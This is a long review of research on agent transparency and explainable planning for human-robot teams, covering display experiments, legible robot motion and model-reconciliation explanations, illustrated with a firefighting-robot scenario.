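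At the fire, the operator could have used such a system to lower the priority of the heat source or to tell the robot that the leader had gone up the rear staircase. After that message, the forecast would have shown the robot and the leader arriving at the same casualty. Even without it, the screen could have shown the robot's estimate of where its teammates were. If that estimate had put the leader on the ground floor, the commander, who had heard the radio call, could have spotted the error. The team's false belief about the leader had stayed hidden partly because it was not written down anywhere.

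*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, describes an earlier model by Lyons, from 2013. The model separates what a robot shows about itself from what it shows about its understanding of the person. The second kind includes the division of tasks and whether the person seems tired or distressed.

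The person also has to contribute to this exchange, which a leader crawling through smoke cannot do by typing. The 2018 paper suggests a chat box for its planning software, which would require either extensive operator training or an agent that can read ordinary language well. Far more agents can do so now than in 2018. However, the paper's experiments tested displays that mainly sent information from the agent to the person. The case for two-way displays rests more on research about human teams than on trials of those displays.

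### Whether people know more about the robot

Some of the first tests used a simulated robotic mule, a small ground vehicle meant to carry a squad's supplies and find its own way to a meeting point. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students follow it on a display and answer questions about what it was doing. One group saw only its current status. A second also saw which parts of the terrain would help or hinder it, and a third saw all of this plus its projected status and uncertainty. Neither the groups' answers nor their workload differed significantly, although the researchers had expected each addition to improve situation awareness.

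The experiment had about 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But a second study of a simulated ground robot, *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic* (2015), also found that fuller displays did not improve situation awareness. It did report that they helped operators calibrate their trust without excess workload.

Selkowitz and colleagues got a better result from the mule in a later experiment, described in the 2018 paper. Each participant used four versions of the display in varying order while also watching for threats, so the researchers could compare the same person's results across versions. People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next actions better when the screen showed all three levels than when it stopped at level 2. It is a little surprising that a forecast improved their understanding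 of the reasons. Perhaps a reason such as "short of time" means more next to an estimate of when the robot will arrive. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit, and workload was the same with every version. The gains were modest, with the display accounting for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

Professionals have shown a similar gain. In an experiment published in 2024 by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, 34 ship navigators assessed traffic situations handled by a simulated collision-avoidance system. They had better situation awareness when the display showed more of what the system had detected and planned, and their workload did not rise.

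On balance, these displays can help people understand what an agent is doing, but people who understand it can still go along with it when it is wrong. Two other series of experiments measured how often people overruled an agent that was sometimes wrong.

### Choosing between two plans

IMPACT was a Pentagon research project on a software agent that helps one operator manage a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. The operator chooses from a set of "plays", such as checking a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles, and the agent works out the details. To study how much information such an agent should show the operator, Army researchers built a simpler simulation in which the agent recommended one plan for defending a base and offered a second as a backup. University students played the operator.

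In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave each participant eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the basic plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added projections and their uncertainty. The agent's recommendation was right in five of every eight missions. In the other three it was wrong because the agent had not taken into account outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

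The more the display disclosed, the better students were at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. They took no longer to decide and reported no more workload, whereas an earlier study by Helldin and colleagues had found that transparency made people take longer and work harder. Their trust also rose, but they had not simply become more willing to agree, since they rejected more of the wrong recommendations.

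The design of the task probably helped, because the agent's errors all came from its lacking information that the operator had. Suppose the agent gives speed, fuel and stealth as the reasons for a plan, and the operator has just read an order that stealth no longer matters. The operator can see from the stated reasons where the plan went wrong. With only a route on a map, the operator would have to guess that the agent had been trying to stay hidden.

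Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, ran a second version of this experiment with 53 students. The agent was still right in five cases out of eight, but the transparency information moved to a separate area below the map. With fuller displays, students again performed better and calibrated their trust better, correctly using more of the good recommendations and rejecting more of the bad ones. Their perceived workload did not rise significantly, but their response time did, probably because they had more to read. A few extra seconds may not matter to someone planning a patrol, but they could matter to a crew like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, which had about a minute in total.

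Published accounts of this second experiment differ on what the displays contained. In the 2018 paper, the simplest display already included the agent's reasoning, the second added projections, and the third also added uncertainty. In the 2020 article, the simplest display showed only the vehicles and routes, the second added reasoning, and the third also added uncertainty. If the 2018 description is right, the experiment shows how much projections help people who already have the agent's reasoning. If the 2020 description is right, the experiment is a closer repeat of the Mercado study, and much of the benefit could come from the reasoning.

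An earlier report on the redesigned screen, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016), found that performance improved when the display included uncertainty, but usability ratings appeared to fall. Mercado's participants had rated their fullest display, which also included uncertainty, as the more usable one. The two teams used different layouts, which may explain the difference.

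An agent's wording also affects how people view it and how much they trust it. *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming* (Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues, 2017) compared critical with complimentary wording, with data from 26 participants. People viewed the agent more favourably and trusted it more when its wording was critical. This held at every level of transparency but was most pronounced when the display disclosed little. Perhaps a critical agent sounds as if it has thought harder, and people with few facts take its tone as evidence. The sample is small, and the greater trust may not be a benefit, because the agent can use the same tone when its plan is wrong.

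### A convoy with a fallible guide

In research on automation, complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. It is most likely when people have several things to do at once and the system has been reliable for some time. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on whether showing people an agent's reasons makes them less complacent. It provides the most detailed evidence that a display can disclose too much.

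In the first experiment, 60 participants, most in their early twenties, each led a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town. They watched camera images for threats, answered questions from their commander and read a stream of messages, some meant for other units. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route. When the convoy came near one, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three missions, and 6 were wrong. Participants could have caught all six by checking the messages and the map, for example when the commander reported that a hazard had cleared.

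The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report behind it. On average, the first group accepted 3.25 of the 6 wrong suggestions, the second 1.14 and the third 2.65. Six members of the first group accepted every wrong suggestion.

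The reason added almost no new information, because the map already showed the hazard. It seems to have worked by directing people's attention. Someone who reads "possible roadside bomb" when deciding knows which of the last dozen messages to recall. All three groups accepted more than nine in ten of the good suggestions, so the second group had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

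It is less clear why showing the report's age did harm. It should have helped, since a report from six hours ago is more likely to be out of date than one from an hour ago, but the researchers had not told people how to use it. They suggest that the number made the situation ambiguous and that people responded by deferring to the agent. They list this as a limitation. A crew who had trained with the display, and knew that any message from command overrides an older report, might have benefited from the same number. The experiment therefore shows that unexplained information can undo the benefit of a reason, not the broader claim that operators can have too much transparency.

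Another 60 people took part in the second experiment, which showed them hazards on the suggested detour as well as on the planned route. RoboLeader's reasons now covered every hazard on both routes and gave each hazard a high, medium or low weight. The percentages below come from the average counts in the two experiments.

| What RoboLeader disclosed | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
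|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on the planned route only** | | |
| Suggestion alone | 93% | 54% |
| Suggestion and reason | 91% | 19% |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 94% | 44% |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | |
| Suggestion alone | 69% | 17% |
| Suggestion and reasons | 68% | 15% |
| Suggestion, reasons and ages of reports | 74% | 25% |

In the second experiment, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. People who could see the hazards on both routes accepted few bad suggestions, whether or not they also had the agent's reasons. The group shown the ages of the reports again accepted more bad suggestions than the group shown reasons alone, but this difference could be due to chance.

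The table also shows that people with the fuller map in the second experiment turned down about three in ten good suggestions, while people with the simpler map in the first turned down fewer than one in ten. When the agent gave no reasons, people with the fuller map made 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 14.1 for those with the simpler map. In the first experiment, people were told only that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. In the second, they could see hazards on the detour, which may have given them grounds to refuse it even when it was the better choice. The two experiments recruited participants separately, so this comparison is weaker than those within each experiment. Still, it suggests that the fuller map mostly made people more cautious, while the short reason in the first experiment made them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

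In the first experiment, the group that made the best decisions trusted RoboLeader least, scoring it 54 out of a possible 84, compared with 59 for the group without reasons and 62 for the group shown the ages of the reports. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was statistically significant. The best group also found the system significantly less usable than the other two did. Chen and colleagues had predicted this, since people who clearly see that an agent is unreliable ought to be wary of it. An army that chose its displays by user ratings could have picked one of the two that left people more complacent.

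Better awareness also did not guarantee better decisions. The group that saw the ages of the reports scored highest on questions about their surroundings but accepted far more bad advice than the group that saw only reasons. Wright and colleagues think the first group noticed more but decided worse because they left the route to the agent and spent the time on the cameras.

Some of these errors may have been misjudgements rather than complacency. Wright and colleagues counted every acceptance of bad advice as complacent and looked for support in decision times, reasoning that a quick decision shows little thought. The times do not fit this theory very well. In the first experiment, people given only the reason accepted bad advice fastest, in about 6 seconds against 8 in the other groups, so they should have been the most complacent. The counts of good and bad advice accepted are more reliable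 than the researchers' interpretation of them.

People also differed in how well they used the information. In the first experiment, people who were good at picturing objects in space gained most from the reason alone. In the second, people with a larger working memory accepted fewer bad suggestions overall. Attitudes to automation, measured by questionnaire, made no difference when the agent gave no reasons, but among people who saw reasons, those inclined to rely on machines did worse. The 2018 paper concludes that an agent might adjust how much it discloses to suit the person and what they already know. This would create a problem for teams, because two members looking at the same robot would see different information.

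### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

University students with an hour or two of training may behave differently from people who have run a system for years. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, studied experienced operators in three experiments. Licensed operating crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear power plant's whole control room.

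The first two concerned automation that acts on single parts of the plant, such as controllers, protective systems and interlocks, which block equipment from operating in unsafe conditions. Crews often cannot see this automation at work. They may find that a valve will not open without being shown that an interlock is holding it shut. Crews appeared to perform better when the displays showed what this automation was doing, as the design principle predicts.

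In the third experiment, automation carried out the procedures that crews normally use to run the plant, and separate agent displays showed what it was doing. The benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about assuming that what works for components also works for agents.

The automation and the way it was displayed had both changed, so the reason for the failure is uncertain. The automation may have been harder to follow. An interlock does one thing for one reason, which fits beside a valve on a diagram, while an agent working through a procedure takes a series of actions that the crew has to compare with the state of the whole plant. Or the separate displays may have been the problem, because people had to look away from the plant to check on the agent. The fire robot's operator would face both problems. The result does not show that transparency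 made the crews worse, but it is a warning from experienced professionals about the kind of system the SAT model was made for.

### What the reviews found

In 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, who later ran the ship-navigator experiment, published a systematic review of 17 studies. They found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding mental workload, when people supervised an agent or responded to its proposals. "Promising" seems the right word because the studies were few and differed in their tasks and in what information was disclosed.

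Bhaskara was more doubtful in 2017, with only five studies to review, almost all from the programmes described above. Showing an agent's reasoning had generally improved performance without increasing workload. But the fullest display did not always produce the best results, and findings on trust and usability conflicted. In the Mercado study, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, whereas in a study of the robotic mule, it rose when the display included the agent's reasoning, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Bhaskara concluded that the research had not settled how much information operators should see, or what kind, and called for work on the psychological processes behind the effects.

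The two reviews can both be right, because an average over many displays can be positive even though particular additions, such as the unexplained age of a report, do harm. The SAT levels are too coarse to predict which additions will do harm. Wright and colleagues treated the age of a report as further reasoning, and someone else might class it as uncertainty, but a designer could not have predicted from either label that people would not know what to do with it.

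### When a display helps people reject bad advice

In the IMPACT and convoy experiments, where stating reasons helped, the operator knew a fact that counted against the agent's advice, and the stated reason made that fact easy to recall. The same could happen at the fire if the screen shows that the robot is going upstairs because of a heat source above the lobby. A commander who knows that the building's boiler is up there can then call the robot back. The message "Searching upper floor" would not have brought the boiler to mind. If nobody knows about the boiler, the stated reason will probably make everyone more comfortable with the detour.

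Showing the reason for a system's advice helps people reject bad advice when they have a separate source of information and enough time to check the reason against it. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had little separate information and little time. When the reason comes from the same faulty data as the advice, it may only reassure people.

Showing reasons can also lead people to check less. In one experiment, participants could verify automated advice with a calculator but lost some money each time they did. A more transparent display led them to verify less and sped up their riskier decisions, but did not make their decisions more accurate. An employer might welcome equally good decisions for less effort. In a system whose errors are rare and deadly, though, a habit of not checking would be dangerous even if it did no harm on most days.

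Showing the automation's confidence in each piece of advice does not solve the problem. In another experiment, when the stated confidence was low, people took longer and rejected more of the bad advice, but they also rejected more of the good advice. Overall, the confidence information made no difference to any measured outcome. People treated a low figure as a general reason for caution, and it did not help them work out what might be wrong with the particular recommendation.

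All of this evidence comes from agents that were wrong far more often than anyone would accept in service. RoboLeader erred in a third of its suggestions and the IMPACT planner in three out of eight. People who see an error every few minutes have much more reason to read the agent's explanations than an operator whose robot has chosen correctly for six months. Research on complacency suggests that people stop looking after such a long run of correct choices. The operator could then miss the reason for the detour even though it was on the screen, as the Asiana pilots missed the word HOLD. Testing this would require many hours of correct advice before the first mistake, and would yield very few mistakes per participant.

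## Planning behaviour that people can read or have explained

An operator may not be looking at the screen, and a team leader crawling through smoke may not have one, but anyone near the robot can still see or hear how it moves. Planning software normally looks for a fast, safe route without accounting for who is watching. Since the early 2010s, roboticists have built planners that also account for what an observer will conclude. Some change the robot's behaviour so that people can read it. Others keep the behaviour and work out what the robot has to tell people so that they can make sense of it.

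### Inferring a goal from a path

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often assumed go together. Legible motion lets a person who does not know the robot's goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what a person who already knows the goal would expect. Similarly, a diary in the writer's usual scrawl is what anyone who knows the writer would predict, but it is less legible than handwriting meant for others to read.

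Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) later gave the full mathematics in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, which means minimising path length, time or some other quantity, and that the likelihood people assign to a path falls exponentially as that quantity increases. Partway through a movement, the observer considers each possible goal G and compares two paths to it: the most efficient one that begins with the path so far, and the most efficient one the robot could have taken from the start.

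P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to G)) / exp(−(cheapest cost from start to G))

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the robot moved. Dividing each goal's result by the sum of the results for all the goals turns them into probabilities.

Suppose a robot may be heading for door A or door B, which are equally likely and each 10 units away. It travels 4 units straight towards A, leaving 6 units to A and 9 to B. The whole trip to A would be 10 units, the shortest possible, so A scores exp(0), or 1. The whole trip to B would be 13 units, 3 more than the shortest possible, so B scores exp(−3), or about 0.05. The probability that the robot is heading for A is therefore 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

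Now suppose the robot covers its first 4 units on a curve that swings away from B, leaving 6.5 units to A and 10.6 to B. Both trips are now longer than necessary. A scores exp(−0.5), about 0.61, and B scores exp(−4.6), about 0.01, so the probability of A rises to 0.98. The curve is less predictable than the straight line, because someone who knew the robot wanted door A would have expected it to go straight there. But it is more legible, because it makes B a much worse explanation of the movement.

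Raising the observer's probability for A from 0.95 to 0.98 may not justify half a unit of extra travel, but the gain is larger when the doors are close together. If the straight path leaves 6 units to A and 6.2 to B, the observer is almost guessing, with a probability of 0.55 for A. A similar curve that leaves 6.5 and 7.2 units raises this to 0.67. Prior beliefs also matter. At the fire, the operator and the leader both expected the robot to stay in the corridor. In the original example, an observer who initially thought B nine times as likely as A would reach only 0.69 for A after the straight path and 0.87 after the curve.

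### How far to exaggerate

Dragan and Srinivasa's software plans a legible path by starting with the most predictable one and adjusting it in small steps. Each step raises the average probability an observer would assign to the true goal, with early moments weighted more heavily. The software exaggerates the movement, much as animators do, without being explicitly programmed to. When the goal lies between two others, the software keeps to the straight path because leaning either way would suggest one of the neighbouring goals.

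With two goals and no limit on the path, the formula gives a higher score to a wider swing, however absurd the path becomes, because it only compares the goals on its list. A real observer can conclude that the robot has broken down or is heading somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the path's total cost, and they call this limit a trust region. In one of their examples, the legible path passes closer to an obstacle than people would expect, to make clear which side the robot is heading for. In a burning building, a designer would have to weigh that clarity against the risk of a collision.

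They tested these ideas on people recruited online. In the first experiment, 432 people watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects. Some participants rated how well the movement matched what they had expected. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned a higher score for identifying it correctly sooner. They scored an average of 6.75 on the legible paths and 5.73 on the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for guessing at random. Participants rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale for matching their expectations. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

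HERB was the exception, because people did not find its direct reach any more predictable than the exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The planner was built on the assumption that people expect the shortest smooth path. That was wrong for this robot, and no single assumption would have been right for all five people.

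The second experiment used the dot and varied how much exaggeration the planner allowed, with 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until the cost limit reached 40, then levelled off. It did not fall significantly even at 320, where the path was very strange. But at 320 people tended to guess either immediately or only near the end, so the researchers showed another 90 people just the first half of the movement. People were more confident and more often right with the limit at 40 than with no exaggeration or a limit of 320. At 320, they were also more inclined to believe the robot was going for neither object. These results support limiting exaggeration, though the value of 40 applies only to that scene and that way of measuring cost.

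### Making tea with a robot

Watching a video is easier than working with a robot, since the viewer has nothing else to do. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to gather the ingredients that went with that colour. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion and what the researchers called functional motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. For functional motion, they picked the least legible of several paths from a standard planner, so it was a poor example of its type.

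People identified the robot's target cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion in the order designed to be ambiguous, where the cups were close together. Seventeen of the 18 participants were faster. There was no difference in an earlier order with the cups far apart, as expected from the formula. The whole task did not get significantly quicker. Some people who had guessed the cup early hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved. Checking is probably sensible when a wrong guess could have serious consequences, and they might have done it less after a week with the robot.

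Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the motion planned to be predictable, which contradicts the theory. The researchers think people convinced themselves that they had expected whatever motion was easy to work with. In a follow-up, 16 people only watched videos and did not have to infer a goal, and about 70% chose the predictable motion as closer to what they expected. If this interpretation is right, asking teammates afterwards whether a robot was predictable will partly measure how smoothly the job went. People also read motives into the functional motion. One said the robot had "tricked" them, although an algorithm had picked its roundabout path at random.

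In later experiments cited by *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), legible motion made people feel safer, more comfortable and more trusting. These are impressions, so they do not show that people's trust was calibrated. According to the paper, researchers know little about how legible motion affects the corrections people give a robot they are supervising.

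The basic formula has changed little since 2013. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it to control how strongly a movement shows its goal, with a newer kind of planner that generates paths by gradually refining random noise. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses it in reverse, to help a robot infer what a person wants from the timing of their corrections.

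Whole plans can be legible too. If the robot picks up a stretcher before it leaves the entrance, people can tell that it is going for a casualty, whichever route it takes. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) addresses legibility at this level, where the robot chooses among actions instead of trajectories. Such implicit signals matter most when the robot has no other way to communicate. When it has other ways, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, suggest treating what to convey, when to convey it and through which sense as a single decision.

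### Plans that match what people expect

A legible path shows people where the robot is going, but they may still wonder why it took the stairs when the corridor looked shorter. For arm movements, a planner can usually assume that people expect a nearly straight path. There is no such default for a search plan, because people's expectations depend on their beliefs about the building, the task and the robot's abilities.

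*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book from the research group that developed much of this work, calls a plan explicable if it is close to one the observer expects. The planner uses the robot's own model and an estimate of what people believe about the robot and its task. Both models list facts about the situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. The planner looks for the plan that minimises the cost to the robot plus a penalty for distance from the nearest expected plan. It needs the robot's own model because people may expect something the robot cannot do.

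A designer can measure the distance by the extra cost that people would see in the plan, or by how many of its actions or intermediate states differ from those they expect. Each action has to be judged along with the rest. In the book's example, a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Another driver would expect the first two actions, but the last makes the whole plan odd. Because an action can raise or lower the distance, the planner cannot safely stop at the first plan that looks good and has to keep searching for better ones within a cost limit.

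Suppose the robot at the fire has to reach a room at the back of the building. It can go along the corridor, or up the stairs, across the upper floor and down again. The team believes the corridor takes 10 minutes and the stairs 16, but water from the hoses has flooded the corridor, which now takes the robot 18 minutes. The designer has set penalties equivalent to 3 minutes for a surprising route and 1 minute for a one-fact explanation.

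| Plan | Travel | Surprise | Explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Stairs without explanation | 16 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Stairs with explanation | 16 | 0 | 1 | 17 |

If the robot cannot communicate, it takes the flooded corridor, because the stairs would save two minutes but incur a penalty of three. If it can send the message "corridor flooded", it takes the stairs.

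The first result is a little alarming because the robot, by doing what the team expects, leaves them believing that the corridor is clear. The team will start to wonder when the robot has not arrived after 10 minutes, and a firefighter may follow it into the water. The penalty covers only surprise at the choice of route, and no other term in the sum accounts for the harm of leaving a false belief in place. So explicable behaviour is safest where the difference between the robot's model and people's does not affect anyone else's work.

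### The smallest correction that makes a plan make sense

The message about the flood is an example of model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argued that earlier planning software explained its plans in a "soliloquy", using only its own model. They proposed that the software should instead find where the listener's model differs from its own and correct those differences. They call an explanation complete if no other plan looks better to the listener than the robot's once the listener accepts the corrections. A minimally complete explanation does this with the fewest corrections.

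The corrections can concern the robot's abilities as well as the situation. In one example, a robot named Fetch must carry a block to another place. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before driving, or it may topple. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up the block and go, and sees the tucking as a waste of time. Telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm solves the problem. This corrects their mental model of the robot, while the news about the flood only updates their picture of the fire.

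To find the smallest explanation, the software searches through versions of the person's model using A*, a standard search method. It starts with the robot's estimate of that model and works out the best plan in it. If that plan is better than the robot's, the software tries changing one belief at a time to match the robot's model, and works out the best plan for each changed version. If no single change is enough, it tries pairs, then sets of three, and so on. It stops at the first version in which the robot's plan is as good as any other. Since it has already tried all the smaller sets, no smaller explanation exists.

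Suppose the team at the fire is wrong about both the flood and the robot's battery level, but the battery has enough charge for either route. In the team's model, the corridor takes 10 minutes and the stairs take 16, so the robot's plan to take the stairs looks worse. Correcting the battery level doesn't change these times. Correcting the team's belief about the flood raises the corridor time to 18 minutes, which makes the stairs the best plan and ends the search. The explanation therefore mentions only the flood. The software can usually avoid testing irrelevant facts like the battery level, because it first tries changes that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan people currently expect.

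A fact is irrelevant in this sense if it does not affect the choice of plan. The commander might still need to know the battery level, for instance to decide whether to send the robot into the cellar afterwards. A minimal explanation gives the reason for the route and does not replace the status display.

A minimal explanation can also stop working when people learn something else. Suppose part of the upper landing has collapsed, adding 9 minutes to the stairs, but a fallen wall has opened a shortcut that saves 9. The team knows about neither, but the two cancel out, so its estimate of 16 minutes is still right and news of the flood is enough to justify the stairs. If somebody then hears about the landing but not the shortcut, the stairs seem to take 25 minutes and the plan looks foolish again. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe minimally monotonic explanations, which remain valid whichever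 of the remaining differences people discover later. Here, such an explanation would mention both the flood and the shortcut from the beginning.

Searching for these explanations is slow because each further difference doubles the number of possible models, and the software may have to solve a planning problem for every model it examines. In tests on toy problems with stacked blocks, finding a minimal explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the two models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. These times are from 2017, but even on faster computers the number of possible models doubles with each difference. The explanations were often much shorter than the full list of differences, about a fifth of it in some domains, but in a set of delivery problems they included nearly every difference.

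### Changing the plan and the explanation together

The first version of model reconciliation explains the robot's best plan, even when a slightly worse plan would need much less explaining. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) instead has the planner choose the plan and the explanation together. The planner minimises the number of corrections in the explanation plus α times the plan's extra cost to the robot, where α sets how much that extra cost counts. The chosen plan must look optimal to people once they have heard the corrections.

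In the flood example, the corridor needs no corrections but takes two minutes longer than the stairs, so its total is 2α. The stairs need one correction and take no extra time, so their total is 1. The robot therefore takes the stairs if α is greater than one half. A designer would set α lower for a robot with a weak radio link, which makes each message harder to send.

The same paper demonstrates the planner with a real robot in a mock search task, where rubble had blocked the commander's expected route. The robot could clear rubble from another passage and send one correction, or use a gap left by a collapsed wall and send three. Even its most explicable plan needed a message, because the route the commander expected was impossible. In the mock task the researchers then gave to volunteers, the robot's lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections on average.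 A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that fully matched people's expectations needed none, but had a cost of 16.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) adds that an action can itself correct a belief. In its example, the observer has a false belief about a door. Seeing the robot open the door corrects that belief, so the robot only has to explain a blocked corridor. If the designer penalizes surprise instead of forbidding it, the robot may accept the penalty and leave out that explanation too. Relying on actions in place of explanations is efficient as long as somebody is watching. At the fire, the operator outside might see the door open on camera, but the leader in the next room would learn nothing from it.

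### Whether people accept the corrections

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the approach in two studies with a mock search-and-rescue task. In the first, 22 people played the robot and had to justify routes to a teammate whose map was out of date. When they could say as much as they liked, most listed every difference between the maps. When asked to use as little information as possible, they mostly gave minimal explanations of the kind the software finds. People were less sure that correcting the map was enough, and many added notes. Some compared the route's cost with that of a specific alternative, a comparison that listeners have to make themselves if they are given only a list of corrections.

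In the second study, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a route the robot proposed, and had to decide whether the route was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly. They also seem to have noticed when an explanation was incomplete and showed only that the route would work. Most found the explanations helpful, and most said their trust in the robot had grown.

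That growth in trust is hard to interpret because the robot in the game never proposed a route that would fail, and its corrections were always true. The experiment shows that people can use accurate corrections to recognise a good plan, but it does not test whether they would notice a bad one. If the fire robot misclassifies a reflection on a dry floor as water, a commander who accepts its flood warning may keep firefighters out of a usable corridor.

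Model reconciliation always moves people's beliefs towards the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues mention in passing that the person might instead use the explanation to start a dialogue and correct the robot. That seems essential for a team, since the leader may be standing in the corridor and can see that it is dry. Chakraborti and colleagues also note that a planner could make a plan look good with explanations that contradict its own model, which would be lying. They rule this out by requiring explanations to agree with the model, but a sincere explanation can still be false if the model is wrong.

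### What people believe and how well they reason

All these methods depend on the robot's estimate of what people believe. The 2017 paper on model reconciliation assumes that the robot has people's model in the same format as its own. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which covers systems that combine step-by-step actions with continuously changing quantities, still describes the original method as relying on this assumption.

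This could fail at the fire if the robot reported the water but the message never reached the commander. The robot's estimate of the commander's beliefs would then include the flood, so it would assign the stairs no penalty and take them without explanation. The commander would see an unexplained detour, even though the robot had calculated correctly from its false estimate.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests several ways to get a better estimate of people's model. In a household or factory, designers can often build it from the usual way of doing a job. In search and rescue, the team and the robot can start with the same map, and the robot can track what it has learned since. It would then need acknowledgements to know which updates had reached the team. When the robot is unsure about some of people's beliefs, it can work with a set of possible models, but ten uncertain facts produce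 1,024 models.

The robot can also learn from examples what people expect. According to *SLOT-V* (2022), most planners for legible motion use an observer model that an engineer has written by hand. The paper proposes learning the model from labelled examples instead. For task plans, researchers have trained software on people's judgements of how much sense the plans made. Learning could capture quirks in people's expectations, such as those about HERB. But major fires are rare and differ from one another, so a fire brigade would have few examples of how a commander thinks during one.

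Even a robot that knew exactly what people believe would have to guess what they infer from those beliefs. Model reconciliation assumes that people can work out the best plan in their own model, as a planner does. In the 2018 study, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the proposed route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the game's heavy fine for approving an impossible route. They also take it as a sign that people find it hard to work out the best route. The participants seemed to split into those who asked almost every time and those who took more risks, so an average setting for how much to explain might suit neither group.

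*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports another gap between the theory and its users, who value some explanations more than others even when all are equally short and sufficient. A measure that counts corrections gives "the corridor is flooded" the same weight as an obscure fact about how the robot turns on landings. A designer can weight each correction separately, but someone then has to learn which ones people find hard to follow.

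The formula for legible motion is less strict, because it treats inefficient behaviour as unlikely rather than impossible. Its results still depend on how strongly people expect efficient paths. In the first example with the two doors, halving the weight on distance would reduce the observer's confidence after the straight path from 0.95 to 0.82. The formula does not specify what the weight should be for a particular person, such as a tired firefighter who has known the robot for a week.

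The robot may also lack a suitable model to reconcile. These methods work on explicit lists of facts and actions, which a controller that learned its behaviour from data may not contain.

### Several people watching at once

Most of this work considers only one observer, but the fire has at least three, and they see different things. A curve that clearly favours door A to someone behind the robot may look like a straight approach to someone in front of it. *Legibot* (2024), a system for service robots that deliver items to people, accounts for each observer's position and the direction they are facing when it plans a legible path. This helps when observers have different viewpoints, if the robot knows where they are, but not when they have different beliefs.

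Suppose the operator has seen the water on camera and expects the stairs, while the leader still expects the corridor. No route matches both expectations, so with a penalty of 3 for each person surprised, the corridor now costs 21 and the stairs 19. If the robot sends the leader one message, the stairs surprise nobody and their cost falls to 17. When people's beliefs differ, explaining therefore tends to work better than adjusting the behaviour, because the robot can tell each person something different but can take only one route.

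Separate messages can also cause confusion when people share a radio channel. The leader has heard about the flood and is satisfied with the robot's route. Then the leader overhears the robot tell the commander about the collapsed landing in answer to another question. The leader hasn't heard about the shortcut, so the route no longer makes sense to them, even though each message was true and sufficient for the person it was meant for. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that minimal explanations can fail in this way when a listener combines them. An explanation that still held after the listener learned more would prevent this, but it would be longer.

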